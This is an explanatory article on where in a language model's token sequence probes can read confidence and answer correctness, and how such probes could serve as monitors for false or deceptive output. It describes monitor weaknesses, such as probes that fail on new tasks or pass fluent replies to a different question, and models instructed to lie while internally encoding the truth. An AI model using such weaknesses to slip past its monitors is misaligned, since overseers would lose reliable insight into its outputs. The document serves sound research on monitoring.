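# Which token positions carry a language model's confidence, and what this means for monitoring

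## What does it mean for a token position to carry a model's confidence?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next token. Some of these numbers also help to predict whether the model's answer is right, which the text itself may not show. Researchers use small classifiers to read them, and these could serve as monitors that flag false or deceptive text while a model is still writing it. How well this works depends partly on which tokens' numbers the classifiers read.

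### Tokens, hidden states and the causal mask

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update for one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

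h′(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′(l) + MLP(h′(l))

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a reply of ten tokens produces 320 vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Only the attention step moves information between positions, by giving each position a weighted sum of the contents of other positions.

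Models that write from left to right put one restriction on attention, the causal mask. It sets the weight on every later position to zero. In the first layer, then, the state at position t can depend only on tokens 1 to t. The second layer draws on first-layer states at positions 1 to t, none of which depends on anything after t, so nothing later gets in there either. The same argument carries through the whole stack:

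h(l, t) = a function of tokens 1, …, t and of nothing else

The model's state at a token position depends on the text up to that position, and later text cannot change it. The state is also the same whether the model wrote the earlier tokens or only read them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, in their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They give the model a question together with the answer it gave earlier, and the state just after the answer is the same as if the model had just written that answer after the same text.

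### One question, four positions

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the model responds "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The example comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). For simplicity, let "Hartford" be a single token and the sentence end in a full stop and a newline.

| Position | In the example | What its hidden state can depend on |
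|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question mark, or a formatting marker after it | The question, and nothing of the response |
| Exact answer token | "Hartford" | The question, the words before the answer, and the answer |
| Full stop | The end of the sentence | The question and the whole sentence |
| Post-answer token | The newline after the full stop | The question, the sentence and its full stop |

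Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. Replacing "Hartford" with "New Haven" makes the answer wrong, while replacing "iconic" with "pleasant" leaves it correct. In "post-answer token", "answer" means the whole reply, so the token is the newline rather than the comma after "Hartford". When a model replies with only the answer word, the newline comes directly after it, so the token is the same whether "answer" means the word or the whole reply.

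A model predicts each token from the state at the position before it, so the probability of "Hartford" comes from the state at "is". The model computes the state at "Hartford" only after it has chosen that word.

No classifier reading only the last prompt token can tell right replies from wrong ones to the same question. Models often choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers the Connecticut question thirty times, with "Hartford" in twenty replies and "New Haven" in ten. The state at the question mark is identical in all thirty cases, so any score computed from it must be the same for right and wrong replies. The best such score is 20/30, the chance of a right answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict this fraction, which they call P(IK), for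 "I know". The states at "Hartford" and "New Haven" do differ from reply to reply, so a classifier could use them to tell right replies from wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal at answer tokens like these.

### Reading a state with a linear probe

The usual instrument is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at one position and layer, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train a correctness probe, researchers have the model answer a few thousand questions, mark the answers against a key, and save the hidden state at the chosen position for each answer. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They train a separate probe for each layer and keep the layer that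 does best on data held out for this choice.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method. It sets w to the difference between the average state for correct answers and the average state for incorrect ones, then scores a new state by how far it lies along w. With the states already saved, this takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

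A more powerful probe, such as a large classifier, might compute the property itself from raw information in the state, so its success would reveal little about the language model. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with a control in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it predicts those labels nearly as well, its accuracy reflects its own capacity.

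Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four right-wrong pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7). The AUROC is therefore 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Halving all four scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it measures only how the scores rank the answers. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers scored at 0.7 turn out right 70% of the time. Scores can rank answers well and be poorly calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.19. The Brier score measures error, so lower is better, and a constant guess of 50% gets 0.25. Training on arithmetic and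 other tasks as well brought it down to 0.04. Poor calibration is acceptable in a monitor that only needs to pick out the most suspicious answers, but it may not be in one that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold.

### Confidence, correctness, truth and honesty

What a probe reads depends on the labels it learned from. Correctness is a property of an answer: "Hartford" matches the key. Truth is a property of a statement, whoever made it, and a single reply can contain many statements. A response that names Hartford and then gets its population wrong is correct as an answer and still contains a falsehood. Confidence is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. Honesty concerns the match between what a model writes and what it internally represents as true. (Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" more broadly, as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration.)

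These can diverge in ordinary cases. A model that learned from bad sources that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven will give that wrong answer confidently and honestly. A model instructed to lie may write "New Haven" while its hidden states still encode "Hartford", and this need not look like uncertainty. A model can also guess correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, which will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random.

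Confidence has at least three measures. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, often averaged on a log scale over the answer. It requires nothing extra, but it measures how likely a particular wording was. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer to a question about the first US president, but the model splits probability between them. A probe score requires access to the hidden states and labelled examples. Verbal confidence requires neither, because it comes from asking the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues have Gemma choose among ten classes that run from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A hybrid called P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and records the probability it gives to the reply "True".

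The measures do not agree closely. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, mean token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, and verbal confidence did so with 0.71. But six summaries of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in the confidence that Gemma stated. Orgad and colleagues compared three measures on replies from Mistral-7b-instruct, another small open model, to a test of which person a pronoun refers to. Averaging the model's raw token scores gave 0.56, P(True) gave 0.45, and a probe on the last token of the response gave 0.82. The comparison favors the probe somewhat, since only the probe was trained on labelled examples of the task.

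In influential early work, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) read P(IK) at the last token of the question. They retrained the whole model to produce it, rather than training a probe on a frozen model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left their models unchanged. They recorded hidden states while two open models read true and false statements on six topics, then trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same classifier on altered versions of such statements and concluded that these representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

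### Readable and used

A token position can carry a model's confidence in two senses. In the weaker sense, a probe on the position's hidden state predicts whether the model's answer is correct. In the stronger sense, the model uses that state when it reports its confidence or acts on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses a main limitation of probing.

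A toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a probe can recover information from an internal value that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs only the second value. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but setting that value to anything else would not change the output.

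To test for use, researchers change something inside the model and watch what it does. They have four main ways of doing this.

Steering adds a direction v to a hidden state, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction might be the average hidden state for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence answers. If the model's stated confidence in "Hartford" then rises, the direction influences that confidence when added at that position.

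Patching replaces a state with one from another run. Kumaran and colleagues first overwrote the answer tokens with an average taken from 100 other trials, which drove Gemma's stated confidence to the bottom class. They then restored the original state at one position and one layer. If the stated confidence recovers at all, that state contains some of what the model needs to produce it. They also transplanted a state from a different question, to check that it transfers a level of confidence and not just the content of an answer.

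Ablation removes information from a model's state to see what the model can no longer do. One can replace the whole state with an average or remove a single direction, h̃ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to properties that probes had found. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result from ablation is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

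Attention blocking sets the attention weights between two chosen positions to zero, usually over a range of consecutive layers. It tests the route information takes, for instance whether the position where the model states its confidence gets information directly from the newline after the answer.

Such tests separate the two claims in real models. Kumaran and colleagues could decode the answer's correctness at both the newline after the answer and the next token. Steering at the newline changed Gemma's stated confidence, but steering one token later had no effect.

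Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split inside a single hidden state. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements wrongly, then broke the state down into thousands of features and compared those used by a truth probe with those that affected the model's answers. Only two of the 16 features that the probe weighted most were among the 16 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating sets of the same size that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 8.5%. That gap is modest and comes from one model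 and one task. Ablating the shared features also didn't make the model honest, since nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

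## What can be read before the model writes its first word?

A language model first computes the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefilling, and then writes its reply one token at a time. Only the last prompt token's state can draw on the entire prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its reply from that state. A probe there adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the state anyway, and the probe's score is ready before the model starts its reply.

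In chat models, the last position before the reply is usually a formatting marker rather than part of the question. Chat software wraps the user's message in these markers, and the last few open the model's turn, so the model has a few more positions in which to process the question after its final word. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried each of these markers when they trained probes on maths and coding problems. They kept whichever did best on validation data and note that the results are sensitive to the choice. According to *IntroLM* (2026), training has shaped the model's internal states at these positions for writing text rather than for judging how complex a prompt is, which is a reason not to expect too much of a plain classifier here.

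### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this position on factual questions. Their direction w, the average state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, gives a new state h the score

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), μ is (2, 1), and a new state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its unusual second number has no effect, because the averages don't differ there.

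Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The models answered at temperature zero, so they always took the most probable next token. The researchers derived the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, and used 10,000 of those questions only to choose the layer. They then applied the direction unchanged to five other sets. Three covered which country a city is in (Cities), when someone was born (Notable People) and which country won an Olympic event (Medals). The other two were simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

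The direction was compared with two other predictors. The first was verbal confidence, a percentage each model gave for how likely it was to answer the question correctly. The second was a classifier whose only input was the question's text, converted into 3,072 numbers by an OpenAI embedding model. That classifier can learn what sort of question a given model gets wrong, but it has no access to the model's states. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

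| Test set | Direction from TriviaQA | Question-text classifier | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable People | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

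On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, and a version built from decision trees beat it for all six. Outside trivia, the direction usually did better, and it won on both Notable People and Cities for every model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that it beat the better rival by 10 to 22 AUROC points (0.01 each) on Notable People and 5 to 18 on Cities, but the scores in their results table give leads of about 6 to 12 points and 7 to 22. Its lead was less consistent on other datasets. The text classifier beat the direction for Qwen on Medals, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's verbal confidence beat it on simple sums.

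The text classifier seems to have learned what hard trivia looks like, which helps little with birth years, while the direction seems to have captured something less tied to the topic. However, directions learned separately on the smaller sets were mostly orthogonal to one another, so at least some of them reflect cues specific to one set.

A threshold set on trivia also transferred less well than the ranking. For Mistral 7B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.76 on Notable People. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it with that threshold as a yes-or-no classifier, accuracy was only 0.52, compared with 0.72 for a classifier fitted to Notable People. Anyone using such a probe as an alarm would need some labelled examples from the new domain. A few may be enough, because finding the direction took little data. Results were robust with 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 matched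 the full 48,540.

None of the methods worked on GSM8K, and adding more trivia examples didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness lie along different directions. The good scores on simple sums seem to conflict with that explanation, and the difficulty may lie in problems with several steps. The sample answers in their GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, and the models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems.

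Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The training labels counted these replies as wrong, yet the questions that led to them scored lower than questions where the model tried and failed. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, and one high-scoring wrong answer put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The direction therefore seems to measure confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't intervene on it, so their evidence only covers what a probe can read. They cite related experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions that respond to whether a model recognises a name. Steering along those directions made a chat model refuse to answer or make things up.

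### Code and mathematics

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs the code against tests. The model's first attempt passed on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into 80% training and 20% test tasks. Di Cicco chose the probe's layer using only the training tasks.

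Prompt length is an obvious shortcut here, since the number of tokens in the prompt predicts success by itself with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line from prompt length n to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and kept only what the line left unexplained:

h′(j) = h(j) − (a(j) + b(j)·n)

A new probe on these leftovers still reached 0.842, so length accounts for little of the signal, but the procedure removes only length. The words in a problem can also predict whether a model will solve it. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests on LiveCodeBench, a classifier using only weighted word counts reached as much as 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the best probe. Those tests used other models and asked whether any of five attempts passed. Di Cicco's result has no such comparison and comes from one model. The reported margin of ±0.008 describes the average over repeated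 splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates how much the score might change on new tasks.

Probes trained on maths can also predict success at maths. Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over three datasets that include GSM8K. The earlier failure on GSM8K therefore looks more like a failure to transfer from trivia than a sign that the token position carries no information about success.

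The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, are more troubling for current models. Going from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but cut the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought the AUROC back to 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a less simple form. But the network was much worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate on another maths set. A plausible cause of the linear probe's drop in AUROC is that when a model reasons at length, more of the outcome is determined after the prompt ends.

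### Waiting for the answer

The alternative is to let the model answer and then read a later position. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) compared the last token of the prompt with the last token of the answer. They trained probes on French questions and tested them on French, English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, using two 8-billion-parameter models and two question sets. On French questions from one set, the probe for Qwen3 8B scored 0.73 at the end of the prompt and 0.82 at the end of the answer. The later position ranked answers better in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and language, and tied in the other.

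Kyriakou and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a probe's predicted probability and the actual share of right answers. In the five languages the probe had not been trained on, the gap was smaller when the probe read before the answer rather than after it in 13 of 20 cases, sometimes by a lot. With Qwen3 8B on Russian questions from the second set, it was 0.21 before and 0.42 after. A probe at the end of the answer may therefore be the worse choice for a fixed alarm threshold in a new language, even if it sorts replies better.

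How much a probe gains from reading the answer depends on the task. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compares probes before and after generation on multiple-choice questions, using models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The average gain from probing after generation was 0.005 in the instruction-tuned versions and 0.030 in the base versions. The gains may be small because the options are already in the prompt, which leaves the model little to work out before it picks one.

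Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, made probes more accurate before the model answers. They inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, and trained them together with a linear probe while leaving the model unchanged. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, GSM8K and medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, their probe at the last prompt token beat an ordinary linear probe that had access to the answer.

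This comparison doesn't show that the early position holds more information, because the method used before the answer is stronger than the one used after it. The inserted vectors also change every state that follows them, so the probe no longer reads what the model would have computed by itself. A system would have to process the question twice to leave the reply unaffected. The method also generalized poorly. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, it scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

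### Acting on an early warning

An early score is most useful for deciding what to do with a question before generating an answer. The simplest choice is to abstain. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, 2026) tests this on questions that come with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. The direction is again a difference of averages, this time between passages that contain the answer and passages that don't, and the system declines to answer when the score is low. On Qwen2.5-7B these decisions were 83% accurate, and applying the direction to a different dataset lowered accuracy by less than three points on average. That was still better than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient. The labels concern whether the passage can support an answer, which is easier to read from a prompt than whether the model will answer correctly.

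A system could also look for a source. Many systems search for documents on every query, even when they don't need to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes adaptive methods that search only when the model seems to lack information, which saves time and often improves the answer. One of these methods searches when the model's draft is uncertain. A probe on the prompt could start the search without needing a draft.

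Routing, which sends each question to a cheaper or a stronger model, has the most evidence behind it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe per model and sent each question to the model with the highest value of

p(i) − λ·c(i)

where p(i) is the predicted chance that model i succeeds, c(i) is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Say λ is 0.5, and a small model costs 0.1 and a large one 0.6. If the probes give them chances of 0.50 and 0.90, the values are 0.45 and 0.60 and the large model gets the question. With chances of 0.88 and 0.93 the small one does. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this rule matched the best single model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

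The probe can use the states of a different model from the one that will answer. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model read each prompt, then used its states to predict the success and reply length of five other model settings. On LiveCodeBench, their router reached 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of sending that model every question. Prediction across models fits the objection that such probes mostly measure how hard a question is.

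*HARISSA* (2026) compares choosing a model before and after generation, using local models of different sizes to answer medical exam questions. A router that picked a size from the prompt alone got 77.3% right in 10.1 seconds per question. Generating an answer at every size and keeping the one with the best probe score got 89.7% right but took 66 seconds. Some of that gain comes from having several answers to choose from, not only from reading the probe at a later token position.

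### One score for "Hartford" and "New Haven"

The thirty replies to the Connecticut question, twenty right and ten wrong, all share one early score, ideally 0.67. With that score, a system that abstains below 0.5 sends all thirty replies, including the ten wrong ones, and a system that abstains below 0.8 withholds all thirty, including the twenty right ones. No threshold can separate the right replies from the wrong ones because, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out, any score based on the question alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among attempts at a single question.

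This limits AUROC across questions as well. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a test and a 30% chance on the other half. A probe that gave each question its exact chance would score only 0.81, since it can't predict which hard questions the model will happen to get right. This limit disappears at temperature zero, where each question has one fixed answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used temperature zero, while Kyriakou and colleagues sampled their answers, which may partly explain why waiting helped so consistently in their tests.

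A model's hidden states on the prompt contain some information about how varied its replies will be. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) sampled four replies from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts, then trained predictors to forecast the reply's average hidden state, and how much that average varies between samples, from the prompt's hidden states. The best forecasts of this spread had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the observed spread on new prompts from the same source, and 0.63 and 0.68 on two other sets of prompts. Spread in hidden states can come from varied wording as well as from conflicting answers, so it isn't yet a measure of doubt. Even a perfect forecast would only warn that different answers are likely, without identifying which one a given user will get.

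## How much more do the words of the answer itself reveal?

A probe on the reply's tokens can score "Hartford" and "New Haven" differently, whereas a score from the prompt is the same for both. Orgad and colleagues tested which tokens work best for this. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Their ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, questions that combine two facts, maths problems, film reviews and several tests of common-sense reading. The models wrote free-form replies, whereas many earlier studies had limited answers to a few words. Each model always chose the most probable next token, so it gave one reply per question. The researchers excluded refusals.

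Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer and position, from the end of the question to the end of the reply. Nearly all models and datasets showed the same pattern. The AUROC was high right after the prompt, fell as the model wrote its opening words and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again toward the end of the reply, but not to the same height. The table shows some of their results, and its bottom row gives the average over all 40 combinations of model and dataset.

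| Model and dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Last token of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B base, pronouns | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B base, does one sentence follow from another? | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
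| Average of all 40 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The answer token beat the last token of the reply in 38 of the 40 combinations and the end of the question in 39. But the gain varies too much between models for one model's figure to represent it. On TriviaQA, the gain over the last token was 0.14 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, 0.02 for the instruction-tuned Llama, and 0.01 for base Mistral.

The last token does worse even though its state can draw on the whole reply, including the answer. The model computes that state to predict what comes next, and the state need not carry a judgment of "Hartford" forward in a form that a linear probe can read.

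Some of the benefit comes from knowing where the answer is. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest raw token score had an AUROC of 0.63 across the whole reply and 0.75 across the answer tokens alone, without any probe. In the two base models, the lowest token probability in the answer matched the probe on trivia. For Mistral, it scored 0.85 and the probe 0.84, and for Llama, both scored 0.82. The probe led on trivia only in the instruction-tuned models, where token probability was less informative. On maths, the probe led in all four models, by 0.09 to 0.18.

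Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled replies to the same question. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, this gave 70% accuracy on maths, compared with 57% for taking the most common answer, and 71% on trivia, compared with 67%. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon. Among trivia questions like this, where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random draw.

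Using the probe to choose answers also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. On questions the same model mostly got right, the most common answer was correct 99% of the time and the probe's choice 89%. For base Mistral on trivia, the probe's choices were slightly less accurate overall than the most common answers (62% against 65%). So the answer tokens hold information about the particular answer, but using a probe to read it doesn't always improve on choosing the most common answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe to the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B and then froze it. The probe's score changed with the answer the model settled on after the user's next message, which also suggests that the signal depends on the answer as well as the question.

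### Finding the answer in a reply

To use this signal, a monitor must first locate the answer tokens. For datasets with a fixed list of possible answers, Orgad and colleagues did this with simple rules. For open questions, they searched the reply for the correct answer from the key. If it wasn't there, they prompted the instruction-tuned Mistral to copy out the words that answered the question. They allowed up to five attempts and dropped the question if none worked.

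A live monitor has no answer key. The key could also have helped the probe a little in these experiments, which used it to locate right answers but used a language model to locate most of the wrong ones. If the two methods tend to stop at different words, such as a surname and a full name, a probe could learn that difference.

A later study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by having GPT-4o extract every answer, right or wrong. Its probe at the last answer token scored 0.78 to 0.82 on TriviaQA for two releases of base Mistral 7B, and 0.78 for base Llama 3 8B, a little below the 0.84 and 0.82 that Orgad and colleagues had reported. Most of the signal survives, and the small drop may have nothing to do with the key, because Luo and colleagues also trained on 2,000 examples per dataset instead of 10,000.

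Extraction is also awkward while the model is still writing. When the word "George" appears, it isn't yet clear whether "Washington" will follow, and the extractor needs the finished phrase, and usually the sentence, to identify which words answer the question. Running a second model also takes time, and the user may already be reading the answer before it finishes. The monitor's timing needn't be exact, though, because the token right after the answer (the comma after "Hartford", for example) worked about as well as the answer's last token. In a test on 1,000 trivia replies, the four models also extracted the answers from their own output 95% to 99% of the time, so the extractor need not be a different model.

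A monitor could instead score every token. The peak in AUROC means that, across many replies, a probe trained at the answer tokens separates right from wrong better than a probe trained elsewhere. It doesn't mean that the answer tokens stand out within a reply, so if the answer's location is unknown, it isn't clear which scores to trust. One way around this is to train a probe on text in which each name, date or number already has its own label. A long reply also contains many claims, so it may have no single exact answer.

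### Probes that fail on other tasks

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence of a general signal for truth than it seems, because they counted a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, as scoring 0.7. Someone using the probe as a real monitor wouldn't know to reverse its scores.

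They also compared each transferred probe with the lowest raw token score in the answer, which needs no training. The probes rarely did much better. Most of the exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, either among trivia, two-fact questions and film roles or among common-sense tests. A probe trained on trivia also carried over to maths, but one trained on maths didn't carry over to trivia, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. A probe trained on one kind of task may therefore be no more useful to a developer than token probabilities on another kind.

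*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also finds that probes generally fail on new tasks and transfer only where their directions line up. But it leaves the explanation for the failure less certain, because it counts two directions as nearly orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5. That standard is loose, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero, and 0.4 would be a substantial overlap.

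*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, though probes could still fail on some kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, so this model has a direction that works across many tasks, even though training on a single task may not find it. This doesn't show that such a probe would work on a task missing from its training data.

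Probes also transfer between sets of factual questions in a newer model. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, rebuilt Orgad and colleagues' probe for Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on questions that need several facts and tested it on three sets that need only one. When the model answered from memory, the probe scored 0.80 on new questions of the kind used in training and 0.75 to 0.86 on the other three sets. This fits the idea that probes transfer within a skill, since all of these questions test recall of facts.

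### Two possible sources of the signal

Suppose a model answers "Columbia" when asked for the capital of South Carolina, and a probe at that word rates the answer as right. The probe might be detecting how well the word fits what the model recalls about South Carolina, or it might be responding to the answer alone, for example because "Columbia" is a familiar name in a fluent sentence. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these cases in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 reasoning models, on four sets of factual questions.

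Their main method was to block attention, which they call attention knockout. They had GPT-4o mark the question's subject ("South Carolina") and the requested property ("capital"). For a probe on layer k, they then blocked attention from all later positions to these tokens in layers 1 to k. They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction switched between right and wrong, and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

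The cases seemed to fall into two clear groups. The probe's probability moved a lot in one and hardly at all in the other, whichever layer the probe read. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect. The pattern was similar when the probe read the token before the answer or the last token of the reply, so it isn't specific to the answer's last token.

Two further tests used the same groups. In token patching, Luo and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject of each with that of another question, leaving the answer unchanged. "Columbia" might then follow a question about the capital of a different state, and a good probe should now classify that answer as wrong. The probe's classification changed much more often in the question-anchored group than in the answer-anchored group. Swapping random tokens had less effect, so garbled text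 alone doesn't explain the result.

The answer-only test ran the model on its reply alone, with the question deleted. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-anchored cases but stayed almost the same for answer-anchored ones, so in the answer-anchored group the scores depended little on the question. A monitor with this weakness could pass a reply that sounds correct but answers a different question.

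Question-anchored answers were also more often right. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, they tended to concern the better-known subjects. Models were also less likely to say they couldn't confidently answer these questions. Luo and colleagues infer that when a model has stored a fact, the truth signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, and that for obscure facts it comes from patterns in the answer itself.

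They turned the distinction into two detectors. One trains a separate probe for each group and blends them:

p = π·p(Q) + (1 − π)·p(A)

Here p(Q) and p(A) are the scores of the two probes, and π is a third classifier's estimate that the case is question-anchored. That classifier reads the ordinary hidden state, with no attention blocked, and identified question-anchored cases with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models for which this figure is reported. If p(Q) is 0.9, p(A) is 0.4 and π is 0.8, the blended score is 0.8.

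The other detector strengthens or weakens the answer's attention to the question, depending on π, before a probe reads the result. Luo and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 10% over competing methods. In their full results for six base models, this detector beat an ordinary probe by 5 points on average. The largest gain was 12 points, on the smallest model, and the gain on Llama 3 70B was 3 to 4 points. Blending two probes gained less, just under 3 points on average and about 2 on Llama 3 70B.

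### Do the two routes exist?

The evidence for two routes depends heavily on how Luo and colleagues define them. A verdict changes only when a score crosses a threshold, so a change depends on where the score started as well as how far it moved.

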